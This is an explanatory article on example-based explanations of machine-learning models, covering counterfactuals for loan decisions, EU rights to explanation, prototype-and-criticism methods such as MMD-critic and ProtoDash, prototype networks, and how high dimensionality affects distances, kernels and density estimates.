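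Her other goals matter too. If she is about to change jobs for better health insurance, advice to stay in her current job could cost her more than the loan is worth. A higher income would help her in many other ways, so it could be the better choice even if it is farther from her current situation.

The lender's interests may also influence the choice. A real lender also sets an interest rate, so it has to decide which rate the counterfactual should lead to. Barocas and colleagues point out that it could choose the most profitable rate, and the applicant might not realise that a cheaper loan was available on other terms.

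An applicant could also lose her chance by waiting too long if the model is non-monotonic, for example if it scores people with two to four years in their job higher than those with five or more. A lender can prevent this by constraining the model to be monotonic during training.

One way to address the problem of choice is to give people several counterfactuals, as DiCE does, or an interactive tool for trying out changes. Both reveal more of the model. If the applicant knows that a model is linear, she can work out exactly where F's cut-off lies from the pair (1, 0) and (0, 1), since only one straight line passes through both points. With more features, she would need one such point per feature. Barocas and colleagues expect firms that worry about trade secrets or gaming to resist giving people this much freedom.

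The lender could instead learn more about each applicant and tailor its advice. But to know whether an applicant could change jobs, it might need to know about her health, family and plans. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox, because the lender would have to invade her privacy to respect her choices.

They suggest that lenders should at least disclose how they generate explanations. They also recommend studying which actions have worked for past applicants and exploring a fiduciary duty, like a lawyer's legal duty to act in a client's best interests. A fiduciary duty would address lenders' self-interest most directly, but it would be a large change for a business that profits from the loan.

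### Misleading counterfactuals

A lender can also mislead people with valid counterfactuals. In their 2021 paper, Slack and colleagues trained neural networks on data about US communities so that a standard search would find counterfactuals at similar distances from the inputs of two groups. An auditor would conclude that the model treated the groups equally. But when the researchers slightly altered the favoured group's inputs, the same search found counterfactuals less than half as far away. This happened with all four search methods they tested, including DiCE and Wachter's. The networks' accuracy stayed within 1% of that of ordinary networks.

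This works because these searches can stop at a local minimum, so the auditor may see a counterfactual that is much farther away than the closest one. Searching from many starting points would make the trick harder to hide. Using a method that guarantees the closest counterfactual would also help, such as those based on satisfiability solvers, which Karimi and colleagues mention in their review of earlier work. Both need more computation than a single search, and Slack and colleagues don't measure how well either would work.

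### What the law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions. Lawyers disagreed for years about whether this amounts to a right to an explanation. The Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

In that case, a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment had found her credit standing insufficient. Dun & Bradstreet, which made the assessment, gave her information suggesting that her credit was very good. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. It also held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough.

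The judgment comes close to describing a counterfactual when it says that the Austrian court "could, inter alia," find it sufficient to tell her "the extent to which a variation in the personal data" would have led to a different result. This wording permits such an explanation without requiring one. The explanation also covers only how the original result would have differed. The Court does not require the company to show that she could make the change, or to give her the contract if she did.

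According to the Court, the main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it. A counterfactual chosen for being easy to act on may serve that purpose badly. Barocas and colleagues warn that such a counterfactual could hide that a decision depended largely on race, because the person can't change their race. The Court also says that the explanation must let people understand which of their data the decision used. A sparse counterfactual leaves out some of that data, so a lender might need to add a list of the features its model uses.

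The judgment also limits how far companies can rely on trade secrets. A company that claims a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria had a law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court found that the GDPR does not allow such a rule.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of decisions that rely on certain high-risk AI systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. The person who uses the system to make the decision must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article doesn't mention how different data would have changed the result, and it applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. The Act was originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review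 reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so its formal date may not change. But it depends on the same high-risk category, and its practical effect before the new dates is uncertain.

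## How prototypes and criticisms are chosen

Unlike counterfactuals, which mostly describe hypothetical people, prototype-and-criticism methods describe a data set through a few of its real members, so their main task is to choose which ones to show. Kim, Khanna and Koyejo (2016) argue in *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize!* that prototypes alone rarely capture a complex data set, and that people also need to see criticisms, the examples that prototypes miss. Their method, MMD-critic, selects both kinds of example by measuring how well a small sample represents a large one.

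### Measuring how well a few points represent many

A kernel is a function that scores how similar two points are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−γ·D²)

where D is the distance between x and y, and γ controls how quickly similarity falls with distance. With γ = ½, a point has a similarity of 1 to itself, 0.61 to a point one unit away, 0.14 to a point two units away, and almost 0 to a point four units away.

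Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares two whole samples. Gretton (2019) defines it as the largest difference between the averages of a function on two distributions, where the function can be any member of a class of smooth functions. If the data include a cluster that the prototypes miss, a smooth function with a bump over that cluster has a higher average on the data than on the prototypes. Nobody has to search for this function, because the kernel gives the answer directly:

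MMD² = A − 2B + C

A is the average similarity between two data points, B is the average similarity between a data point and a prototype, and C is the average similarity between two prototypes. A and C include each point's similarity to itself. If every data point is a prototype, A, B and C are equal and the MMD is zero.

### MMD-critic step by step

MMD-critic searches for the set of prototypes with the smallest MMD² from the data. A is the same for every set, so the method maximises 2B − C. In slides on the MMD-critic paper, Jitkrittum (2017) calls 2B the relevancy and C the redundancy. Relevancy is high when the prototypes resemble many data points, and redundancy is high when they resemble each other.

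Trying every possible set would take too long on a large data set, so MMD-critic chooses prototypes greedily. It starts with none and repeatedly adds the point that raises the objective most, until it has the number the user chose. Under certain conditions on the kernel, the result is provably not far below the best possible.

MMD-critic finds criticisms using the witness function, which is a point's average similarity to the data minus its average similarity to the prototypes. The function is positive where the prototypes under-represent the data and negative where they over-represent it. The method selects the non-prototype points whose values are furthest from zero.

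Suppose the data are the four numbers 0, 1, 2 and 6, and the kernel is exp(−(x − y)²/2). The number 1 has similarities of 0.61, 1, 0.61 and 0 to the four points, so B is about 0.553. With a single prototype, C is 1, so the objective is 2 × 0.553 − 1 = 0.107.

| Point | Objective as the only prototype | Objective if added to 1 | Witness value when 1 is the only prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.129 | 0.185 | −0.171 |
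| 1 | 0.107 | – | – |
| 2 | −0.129 | 0.186 | −0.171 |
| 6 | −0.500 | 0.303 | 0.250 |

If the user asks for one prototype, MMD-critic chooses 1 as the prototype and 6 as the criticism. If the user asks for two, greedy selection adds 6 to the prototypes, because 0 and 2 are too similar to 1. The criticism is then 0, narrowly ahead of 2, although 0 is an ordinary member of the main group. Whether a point is a prototype or a criticism can therefore depend on how many prototypes the user asks for.

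When the user wants several criticisms, the objective adds the logarithm of the determinant of their similarity matrix. Without this term, the criticisms might all come from the same neglected cluster. For two criticisms with similarity s, the term is log(1 − s²), which is −0.02 for the pair 0 and 2 but would be −4.6 for two points 0.1 apart. Witness values can't exceed 1 in size with this kernel, so two near-copies could add at most 2 to the objective, too little to offset a penalty of 4.6.

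*MARGIN* (2017) selects prototypes and criticisms together. It links similar points in a graph and measures how much MMD scores vary between neighbours. It then takes prototypes from regions where the scores vary little and criticisms from regions where they vary a lot. A classifier trained only on these criticisms made more test errors than one trained on MMD-critic's, which suggests that *MARGIN*'s criticisms were less representative of the data.

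### What counts as a criticism

The word "criticism" comes from statistics. *Statistical Model Criticism using Kernel Two Sample Tests* used the witness function to find where a statistical model most misrepresents its training data. In MMD-critic, the prototypes take the place of the statistical model, so a criticism is a point that the prototypes represent poorly. The classifier being explained may still handle that point well.

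A criticism also need not be an outlier. In the example, 6 makes up a quarter of the data. Suppose instead that the data contain thirteen copies each of 0, 1 and 2, and one 6. The best single prototype is still 1, but the witness value at 6 falls to 0.025. The values at 0 and 2 are about −0.040, which is larger in absolute value, so the criticism now comes from the main group. In a large data set, a single unusual point has almost no effect on the witness function, so MMD-critic is better at finding groups that the prototypes miss than at finding isolated errors.

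The results that Jitkrittum reproduces from the paper seem consistent with this. For photographs of two dog breeds, the criticisms included dogs in motion, a black-and-white picture, and dogs in costumes. Kim and colleagues described the costume pictures as unusual but potentially frequent.

The kernel can matter more than the number of prototypes. If we replace the kernel in the four-point example with the much wider exp(−(x − y)²/50), the best single prototype becomes 2 and the criticism becomes 1, while 6 now has the smallest witness value of the remaining three points. A wide kernel mainly compares averages, and 2 is the closest point to the overall average of 2.25. The Alan Turing Institute's *Prototype and Criticism Models* lists dependence on the similarity measure and the need to choose the number of prototypes as limitations. Someone who uses the prototypes to classify new cases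 can tune both by measuring errors, but there is no equivalent test when the aim is to show people what the data are like.

### Medoids, coverage and weights

An older method, k-medoids, chooses k data points that minimise the total distance from every point to its nearest chosen one, but it doesn't choose criticisms. On the four numbers, 1 and 2 tie as the best single medoid, each with a total distance of 7. K-medoids counts the full distance to 6, whereas the Gaussian kernel gives 6 almost no influence on the choice between 0, 1 and 2. With two medoids, the best pair is 1 and 6.

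Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype selection for interpretable classification*, treat the problem as one of coverage. Each prototype covers all the points within a fixed radius of it. A good set of prototypes for a class covers as many of that class's points as possible and as few points of other classes as possible, and it is small. Their preferred algorithm is greedy. At each step, it scores every candidate by

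newly covered points of its class − covered points of other classes − λ

where λ is the cost of adding a prototype. It adds the candidate with the highest score and stops when no score is positive, so the user sets the radius instead of the number of prototypes.

With a radius of 1.5, λ = ¼ and a single class, the point 1 covers three of the four numbers and scores 2.75. The point 6 then covers only itself and scores 0.75. Every other point would now score −0.25, so the algorithm stops with 1 and 6 as the prototypes.

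Class labels change which prototypes are chosen. Suppose the applicants at 0 and 1 are refused and those at 2 and 6 are approved. The algorithm now chooses 0 for refusals, because 1 also covers the approved applicant at 2, and it chooses 6 for approvals. The applicant at 2 gets no prototype, because the circle around 2 covers one person from each class. For this reason, Bien and Tibshirani's prototypes tend to lie in the interior of a class, while a counterfactual chosen for proximity lies close to the boundary between classes. A refused applicant who saw only the prototype at 6 would greatly overestimate what approval requires.

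Bien and Tibshirani tested their method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits from US postcodes. The most accurate version kept 3,372 of them as prototypes, including 493 of the 1,194 0s but only 7 of the 1,005 1s. People write the digit 1 in much the same way, and the first prototype chosen, a 1, covered 986 of the 1s. Classifying new digits by their nearest prototype gave an error rate of 2.49%, compared with 3.09% using every training image.

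However, the set that classifies best is too big to be a good summary. After the first 458 prototypes, each of the remaining 2,914 covered no new image except itself. A higher λ would exclude these images, but Bien and Tibshirani found that test error kept falling as they lowered λ. Prototypes that classify accurately therefore do not necessarily explain the data well to a person.

*ProtoDash* (Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi, 2017) extends MMD-critic by giving each prototype a weight of zero or more. In the four-point example, MMD-critic counts 1 and 6 equally, although three of the four points are near 1. ProtoDash gives them weights of about 0.55 and 0.25, which reduces the MMD² from 0.115 to 0.050. The weights also break a tie between this pair and the pair 0 and 2, which has the same MMD² with equal weights, but whose best weights reduce it only to 0.084.

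To choose its next prototype, ProtoDash takes each candidate's average similarity to the data, subtracts its weighted similarity to the existing prototypes, and picks the point with the highest result. This result is a weighted version of the witness function, so the chosen point is the one that the current set under-represents most. For example, if the data points are 0, 1, 2 and 6 and ProtoDash has already chosen 1, the results are 0.10 for 0 and 2, and 0.25 for 6, so it chooses 6. It then recalculates all the weights. In a test on a retailer's data, ProtoDash was over three times faster than a version that tried out every candidate in full, and almost as accurate.

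Gurumoorthy and colleagues define criticisms as the points farthest from the prototypes, or those with the least weight. With two prototypes, the one with the least weight is the point 6, which MMD-critic chose as a criticism when allowed only one prototype, so the difference between a prototype and a criticism is more clearly a matter of degree.

ProtoDash can also choose prototypes from one data set to represent another. Gurumoorthy and colleagues used this to find the retailer's ordinary customers who best represented members of its loyalty scheme. The retailer's experts told them that 83 of the 100 customers with the highest weights joined the scheme the following year. That proportion is high, since the records showed only 9,878 customers joining a year earlier. However, there is no matching figure for the other methods. A lender could use ProtoDash in the same way to find the approved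 customers who best represent its refused applicants. This would make the examples more contrastive, because they would show people who received the foil (approval) but otherwise resembled those who were refused.

The paper also treats a similarity between answers to health questionnaires as evidence that early childhood affects income. Prototypes can't support that conclusion because they show only that two sets of answers have a similar pattern, which could have many causes.

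### What real examples reveal about a model

These methods only select from existing data, so they create no off-distribution inputs. MMD-critic and ProtoDash can also run on raw features without using the model, and their results then don't depend on how the model extrapolates.

This protection disappears if the prototypes are averages. The average of 0, 1, 2 and 6 is 2.25, which isn't in the data. Bien and Tibshirani found that averages of handwritten digits were blurrier and less varied than the prototypes chosen by their method.

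The drawback of using only real data is that these methods don't test the model by changing its inputs. With a kernel on raw features, they don't use the model at all, so the lender would get the same examples under F and G.

Poché and colleagues describe running a model on the chosen examples as a way to find its weaknesses. The lender's prototypes near (0, 0) and (2, 2) wouldn't distinguish F from G, because both models make the same decisions there. But suppose one of the criticisms is a person with an average income and savings of 1. About 1% of people with her income have savings that high, so she is unusual but real. F gives her a score of 1 and approves her, while G gives her 0 and refuses her. Comparing the two models on her would show that they differ, without the need to create a hybrid.

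Real examples could also expose the disguised model that Slack and colleagues built, because an auditor who ran only real records would always see its discriminatory decisions. She still might not discover what caused them, since few people of different races share a postcode when race and postcode are closely correlated.

The examples are also limited to the data the lender has collected. The Alan Turing Institute warns that the results may not generalise if the deployment data differ from the training data. After a recession, for example, the old prototypes might no longer be typical, and the old criticisms might not resemble the new applicants.

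### Measuring similarity inside the model

Prototypes can describe a model more directly if the model's own calculations determine which points are similar. Each layer of a neural network turns an input into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a kernel can compare embeddings instead of raw features. DEEL's *MMDCritic*, a current software implementation, lets the user choose which layer of a trained model to use. It can also explain a single case by returning the prototypes closest to that input.

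The two lending models have no layers, but we can use their scores as a simple embedding. For example, if two people both have an income of 1 but one has savings of 0 and the other has savings of 1.8, a Gaussian kernel with γ = ½ gives them a similarity of 0.20 on the raw features. Their similarity is also 0.20 on F's scores, which are 1 and 2.8, but it is 1 on G's scores, because both people score 2. One prototype can therefore represent both people equally well under G, while they may need two under F, so the selection now depends on the model.

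But this hides the person with an average income and savings of 1. G gives her the same score as someone with average savings, so in G's embedding she is identical to a typical applicant and would not stand out as a criticism. If savings do affect repayment, refusing her may be a mistake, and the lender should look at her case. A lender checking a model therefore has good reason to use both raw features, which are better for finding cases the model may have overlooked, and embeddings, which are better for showing which cases it treats alike.

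Random forests provide a natural measure of similarity. A forest consists of many decision trees, and each tree sorts inputs into groups called leaves using a series of tests, such as whether income is above 1.5. The similarity of two inputs is the proportion of trees that put them in the same leaf. If one tree splits the four numbers at 0.5 and a second splits them at 1.5, then 0 and 1 have a similarity of ½, while 2 and 6 have a similarity of 1. The point 6 was a criticism under the Gaussian kernel because it was far from the others, but that distance has no effect in this forest. Tree similarity also removes the need to decide how many pounds of income equal a year of employment, since the forest's splits determine what counts as a large difference.

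Inputs that are similar in an embedding aren't always similar in how the model decides on them. An embedding from an early layer may contain differences that don't affect the output, so two inputs can be far apart in it and still get the same output for the same reasons. *Prototypical Self-Explainable Models Without Re-training* (2024) addresses this with a method called KMEx, which keeps the trained network up to the embedding, finds prototypes by clustering there, and replaces the final classifier with a transparent one based on the prototypes. The paper reports that the new model performs similarly to the original. The prototypes determine the new model's decisions, so the lender would have to use that model for the explanations to apply.

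Other methods use the model's behaviour to decide what is typical. Poché and colleagues describe M-PEER, which uses both the training data and the model's outputs to choose prototypes for models that predict a number. *Understanding the Extra Ordinary* (Dreyer, 2024) compares the concepts a network uses for one prediction with those it typically uses. A large difference can reveal an unusual input or a decision based on a misleading pattern in the data, so it is closer to a criticism of the model than MMD-critic's criticisms are.

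*ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy* (2017) selects images by how easily an adversarial attack changes their label. Its prototypes keep the correct label after ten steps of the attack, while its criticisms lose it after one. The user sees only real images, but the selection depends on how the model responds to altered ones. The altered images may be off-distribution, so the method loses some of the protection that real examples provide.

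### Networks that classify by comparison

A developer can also build the comparison with prototypes into the model from the start. ProtoPNet, introduced in 2019, classifies pictures by comparing parts of them with parts of training images. Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues (2025), in *This looks like what?*, explain how it works:

1. An image network turns the picture into a grid, with a list of numbers for each position.
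2. The model compares every position with every prototype, which is a list of numbers of the same length.
3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest similarity score found anywhere in the picture.
4. It multiplies these scores by positive weights and adds them up to get a total for each class.

Suppose a bird's head matches a woodpecker prototype with a score of 3, its wing matches another with a score of 2, and the prototypes' weights are 1.2 and 1, respectively. The woodpecker total is 3 × 1.2 + 2 × 1 = 5.6. If no other class has a higher total, the model labels the bird a woodpecker. The explanation shows the user the matching parts, the scores and the weights.

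Training first adjusts the image network and the prototypes together, so that parts of a picture move closer to prototypes of their own class and away from those of other classes. It then replaces each prototype with the numbers that represent the nearest part of a real training image, which lets the model show a real image for each prototype. Finally, it adjusts the weights. The word "prototype" has a looser meaning in some other networks. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025), for example, prototypes are neurons whose activations help to explain the output.

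The objection that prototypes describe only the data does not apply to ProtoPNet, because its output is the weighted sum that the user sees. It also needs no perturbed inputs. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5%, and combining several ProtoPNets can improve it, according to appliedAI's seminar slides, *prototype networks*. The approach can also find meaningful features. Elhadri and colleagues describe a related model, PIP-Net, that learned prototypes matching a standard medical classification of ankle fractures.

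The weak point is the similarity score. A high score means that two lists of numbers are close, and the user has to guess what the corresponding pictures have in common. The model might have matched two birds' heads by their colour, shape or texture. Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers published between 2019 and 2025, and found several ways in which the pictures can mislead:

- The highlighted part of the image may not line up with what the model matched.
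- A prototype may show the background instead of the object, because the model has learned a bias in the data set.
- The displayed rectangle may contain several things at once. In a model of house prices, large patches of a neighbourhood covered so many elements that nobody could tell which one mattered.
- The model may give high scores to parts that look different to people. In one example, ProtoTree, a version that arranges prototypes in a decision tree, gave scores of 0.960 to 0.993 to matches that a person might not consider similar.

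These findings show that the problems exist, but not how often they occur. The problems also come partly from early designs. Later models share prototypes between classes to reduce duplicates, or let people remove prototypes that show the background. PIP-Net can leave a picture unclassified when no prototype matches confidently. But a person can only remove a bad prototype after recognising what it represents, and Elhadri and colleagues point out that this is hard when one prototype mixes several concepts. They conclude that these models are not yet a competitive alternative to methods that explain an existing model. Of the 53 papers, 42 were about images and only two about text.

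Researchers have recently tried to explain why a picture matches a prototype. LucidPPN, discussed by Elhadri and colleagues, separates out the role of colour but leaves shape and texture unexplained. Poché and colleagues describe a more general method by Nauta and colleagues, which changes a picture's hue, shape or other characteristics and measures how far the similarity score falls. If the score falls a lot when the hue changes, colour was probably important to the match. This method is a perturbation-based attribution of the similarity score, and an altered picture, such as a bird with an unnatural hue, may be off-distribution.

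## What high dimensions do to distances, densities and examples

The lending example has two features, but a small image of a handwritten digit has 784 pixels, and some tables have over 100 columns. Each feature is one dimension of the space of possible inputs. The "curse of dimensionality", a term that *The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* (2021) traces to Bellman in 1961, refers to the problems that arise as the number of dimensions, d, grows. Three of these problems matter for explanations: distances become nearly equal, almost every pair of points is dissimilar under a fixed-width kernel, and density estimates need far more data.

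### Distances even out

Suppose the lender records d independent features, each with a standard normal distribution. The squared distance between two random people then averages 2d, with a standard deviation of √(8d). The ratio of the standard deviation to the average is √(2/d), which is 1 for two features, 0.45 for ten, 0.14 for 100 and 0.04 for 1,000.

A search for the nearest example depends on the extremes. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) measures these with the relative contrast, which is the gap between the farthest and nearest distances divided by the nearest. The following are typical values for an applicant who is exactly average on every feature, in a file of 10,000 other people:

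| Independent features | Distance to nearest person | Distance to farthest person | Relative contrast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 4.4 | 370 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 6.0 | 5.7 |
| 100 | 7.4 | 12.8 | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 29.0 | 34.3 | 0.2 |

With 1,000 features, about 63% of the people in the file are at most 10% farther away than the nearest person. Pestov, in *On the geometry of similarity search*, attributes this to concentration of measure, the tendency of smooth functions on high-dimensional spaces to take nearly the same value almost everywhere.

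High dimensionality makes methods that pick real examples by distance less reliable. NICE starts from the nearest suitable person, and a small measurement error or a different scale for one feature could make someone quite different the nearest. FACE links people who are less than ε apart, and with 1,000 features ε has to fall in a narrow range. An ε of 42 would link about 0.3% of all pairs, while 47 would link about 99%. Bien and Tibshirani's prototypes cover a fixed radius, which also has to fall in a narrow range.

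Low contrast doesn't always make the nearest neighbour meaningless, however. *The Curse Revisited* (2021) gives cases where the relative contrast shrinks to zero, but a noisy point still very probably picks its correct neighbour. Suppose two groups of applicants are described by 10,000 features, and the groups' averages differ by 0.45 on every feature. Squared distances average 20,000 within a group and about 22,000 between groups, so members of the other group are only 5% farther away. But squared distances within a group have a standard deviation of just 283, so the gap is about seven standard deviations, and an applicant's nearest neighbour almost certainly belongs to her own group. *The Exploitation of Distance Distributions for Clustering* similarly argues that the curse doesn't apply if the distribution of distances has more than one peak.

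If the groups differed on only ten of the 10,000 features, the gap would be 2 instead of 2,000, too small to distinguish from the noise. Nearest examples therefore remain informative when many features carry the same signal, but not when a few useful features are mixed with thousands of irrelevant ones.

### Fixed-width kernels vanish

With the kernel exp(−‖x − y‖²/2), the average similarity between two random people is 3^(−d/2) for d independent features, which is 0.33 for two features, 0.004 for ten and about 10⁻²⁴ for 100.

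This damages MMD-critic most directly, because its witness function includes each person's similarity to herself, which is 1. With 10,000 people and 100 features, that outweighs all her other similarities combined, so almost everyone who isn't a prototype has a witness value of almost exactly 1/10,000. The differences are so small that ordinary computer arithmetic, which keeps about 16 significant digits, would record nearly all of these values as equal, and these people would look equally unrepresentative. The method would still return criticisms, but they might depend only on the order of the records in the file.

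Widening the kernel prevents the similarities from vanishing. If the lender uses exp(−‖x − y‖²/2d), the average similarity stays close to 0.37. But with 100 features the standard deviation of the similarities is only about 0.05, because the distances are nearly equal. A wide kernel is also worse at finding small groups that the prototypes miss, as with the four numbers in the previous section.

### Densities need too much data

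A kernel density estimate places a small bump over each data point and adds the bumps up. *Neural Density Estimation and Likelihood-free Inference* (2019) points out that in d dimensions, N bumps of half-width ε cover a volume of at most N(2ε)^d. For 10,000 bumps of half-width 0.1, this limit is 16 times the volume of a unit cube when d is 4, but only about 0.1% of it when d is 10. The estimate is zero outside the bumps, including at many realistic inputs.

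The data needed to prevent this grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, d. According to *Density Estimation*, course notes from Carnegie Mellon University, the squared error for a reasonably smooth density falls in proportion to n^(−4/(4+d)), where n is the sample size. Matching the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension then takes 100^((4+d)/5) points. A table in *The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of statistics notes, gives 251 points for two dimensions, 3,981 for five and 63,096 for eight. The same formula gives about 400,000 for ten dimensions and 4 billion for 20, ignoring constants that also change with d.

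Such figures depend on how we measure error. *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates* (Scott and Wand, 1991) found that the required samples are substantially smaller for absolute error than for squared error. But the exponential growth is harder to avoid. *Minimax density estimation for growing dimension* (2017) shows that for the error to shrink to zero, the number of features, d, must grow at least slightly more slowly than the logarithm of the number of people, n. Doubling the number of features therefore requires roughly squaring the number of people.

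Every method that checks plausibility with a density has to deal with this, including Artelt and Hammer's density-constrained search. *Density Estimation* calls precise estimates in high dimensions "hopeless" and recommends settling for an approximation that finds the regions with a lot of data. Each way of doing so requires an assumption:

- **Independence.** Treating the features as independent leaves only one-dimensional densities to estimate. But under this assumption (2, −2) is exactly as likely as (2, 2), so the estimate misses the correlation between income and savings.
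- **A few links between pairs.** We can keep the strongest pairwise relations, as long as they form no loops, and ignore the rest. This would rule out (2, −2) but miss any implausible combination that needs three features to detect.
- **A fixed shape.** Artelt and Hammer use a Gaussian mixture. A single Gaussian cluster with 100 features has 5,050 variances and covariances to estimate, which is feasible with a large file, but real clusters may have a different shape.
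- **Blurring.** With a bandwidth that doesn't shrink as data accumulate, we estimate a blurred version of the density, and the error falls quickly whatever the dimension. This guarantee is for absolute error, though, and the blurred density at a typical point can be so small that the error exceeds it.

The lender can at least calibrate the cut-off for plausibility. *Density Estimation* describes a test that adds the candidate to the real cases, ranks them all by estimated density, and rejects the candidate if it is in the lowest 5%. A new person from the same distribution has at most a 5% chance of rejection, however bad the density estimate is. But the test isn't guaranteed to reject unrealistic inputs. If the estimate assigned the same density to every input, the 5% limit would still hold, but the test would accept any counterfactual.

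Even a perfectly accurate density estimate can mislead in high dimensions. With 100 independent features, the density at the average is about e⁵⁰ times the density at a typical person, yet the nearest of 10,000 people is at a distance of 7.4 from the average. A search for the most likely approved input, such as PAR's search within a limited distance, would pull applicants towards an average that almost nobody resembles.

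### Does the nearest counterfactual become unstable?

In *Evaluating Robustness of Counterfactual Explanations*, Artelt, Vaquet and colleagues (2021) studied how far a counterfactual moves when the input changes slightly. They were concerned about fairness, because a lender might tell one refused applicant that she needs a small increase in income, but tell a financially similar applicant that he needs a large one and other changes too.

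For a linear classifier, they derived the expected movement exactly. Let w be the classifier's weights, scaled so that w has length 1.

1. The closest approved point to an input x lies in the direction of w, at right angles to the cut-off.
2. Add random noise δ to x. The part of the noise along w, which is (w·δ)w, changes only the distance to the cut-off, so it doesn't move the closest approved point. The rest of the noise moves that point by the same amount as the input.
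3. By Pythagoras' theorem, the counterfactual moves by a squared distance of ‖δ‖² − (w·δ)².
4. If the noise in each feature is an independent standard normal, ‖δ‖² averages d and (w·δ)² averages 1. The expected squared movement is therefore d − 1.

Under model F, for example, moving the refused applicant from (0, 0) to (0.3, −0.1) moves her counterfactual from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.7, 0.3).

Artelt and colleagues interpret this result as a curse of dimensionality for closest counterfactuals, at least where the data are locally high-dimensional. But the input also moves, by an expected squared distance of d. The counterfactual's expected squared distance rises from 50% of the input's with two features to 99% with 100, and in this setting the counterfactual can never move farther than the input. The absolute movement grows because adding the same noise to more features adds more noise in total.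 If we fixed the input's expected squared distance at 1, the counterfactual's would be 1 − 1/d, which is always less than 1.

The applicant cares less about where the counterfactual is than about what she has to change. That change is the difference between the counterfactual and her own input, and the noise alters it only by (w·δ)w, which has an expected squared length of 1 in any dimension. The recommended direction is always w. A linear model therefore gives similar applicants similar advice, so the formula doesn't describe the unfairness that worried Artelt and colleagues.

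That unfairness can arise with other models, even in one dimension. Suppose a model approves anyone whose value is below −1 or above 1. The closest counterfactual is just below −1 for someone at −0.01 and just above 1 for someone at 0.01, so two almost identical people get opposite advice.

Artelt and colleagues also tested real data, adding standard normal noise to every feature. They report the median Manhattan distance that the counterfactuals moved, both for the closest counterfactuals and for plausible ones found with a density constraint. The results for softmax regression are below, with the average distance the noise moves the input, about 0.8 per feature.

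| Data set | Features | Movement of input | Movement of closest counterfactual | Movement of plausible counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | 13 | 10.4 | 10.16 | 1.87 |
| Breast cancer | 30 | 23.9 | 24.04 | 22.48 |
| Handwritten digits | 64 | 51.1 | 53.71 | 48.78 |

The closest counterfactuals moved about as far as the inputs did, which fits the formula. In a separate test on artificial clusters, instability rose with the number of dimensions for two non-linear classifiers. The noise was again standard normal in every feature, so its total size also grew with the number of dimensions.

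Plausible counterfactuals moved less on all three data sets, but the improvement was 82% on wine and only 9% on digits. This gap doesn't establish that high dimensions make the density constraint less effective, because the data sets differ in much more than dimension, including their number of classes. Artelt and colleagues also used principal component analysis, which replaces the features with fewer combinations of them, to reduce the digits to 40 dimensions and the breast-cancer data to five. Wine kept all 13. The breast-cancer model had the fewest dimensions, but its counterfactuals improved by only 6%, possibly because a constraint on five combinations leaves movement in the other 25 directions unrestricted.

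A counterfactual that barely moves when the input changes also isn't necessarily fairer. On the wine data, the inputs moved by about 10.4 and their plausible counterfactuals by about 1.9, so the recommended changes must typically have differed by at least 8.5. Plausible counterfactuals give similar people similar target feature values, even if they need different changes to reach them. Closest counterfactuals from a linear model recommend similar changes, which may matter more to someone seeking a loan.

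### Low intrinsic dimension, embeddings and sparsity

The calculations for independent features are a worst case, because real features usually depend on each other. *On the Difficulty of Nearest Neighbor Search* (2012) finds that this dependence slows the concentration of distances. If each pair of 100 features has a correlation of 0.3, the relative spread of their squared distances is 0.45, the same as for about ten independent features. Data like these have a low intrinsic dimension, meaning a few underlying quantities account for most of the variation. According to *Breaking the curse of dimensionality with Isolation Kernel* (2021), many data sets used in practice have a low intrinsic dimension, and nearest-neighbour classifiers remain reasonably accurate in high dimensions. Density estimation can benefit too, and *Uniform Convergence Rate of the Kernel Density Estimator* (2018) derives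 error rates that adapt to the intrinsic dimension.

Relying on low intrinsic dimension assumes that the inputs we want to judge lie near the same surface as the data. Real applicants do, but a hybrid or a candidate counterfactual may not. Densities can also break down, and *Density Estimation* gives the example of points exactly on a circle in the plane. The circle has no area, so the density on it is infinite, and standard selection methods shrink the bandwidth to zero. The notes recommend using the blurred density instead, but don't specify how much to blur.

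A learned embedding can reduce the dimension. If a network maps 1,000 features to ten roughly independent numbers, the relative spread of squared distances rises from 0.04 to 0.45, and the average similarity under a fixed-width kernel rises from practically zero to 0.004. MMD-critic can then find real differences between people if the embedding has kept the ones that matter, but model G's embedding hid unusual savings.

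Embeddings can also have hundreds of dimensions. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* studies retrieval-augmented generation, in which a language model receives the passages whose embeddings are nearest to the user's question. The paper argues that when the relative contrast collapses, the choice of passages becomes very sensitive to noise. The same could happen to the choice of prototypes or neighbours. But low contrast alone doesn't prove that the neighbours are wrong, as *The Curse Revisited* shows. A better check is to add a little noise to the inputs and see whether the method still selects the same examples.

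Sparsity also helps because people can't easily compare two long lists of numbers. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that showing someone the nearest training examples can be impractical when each has hundreds or thousands of features, because it isn't clear which features matter. In their example, a classifier labels a handwritten digit as a 4 because the nearest training image is a 4. The digit's closest counterfactual, which the classifier labels as a 9, changes only 13 of the 784 pixels, and those pixels show which parts of the shape distinguish a 4 from a 9.

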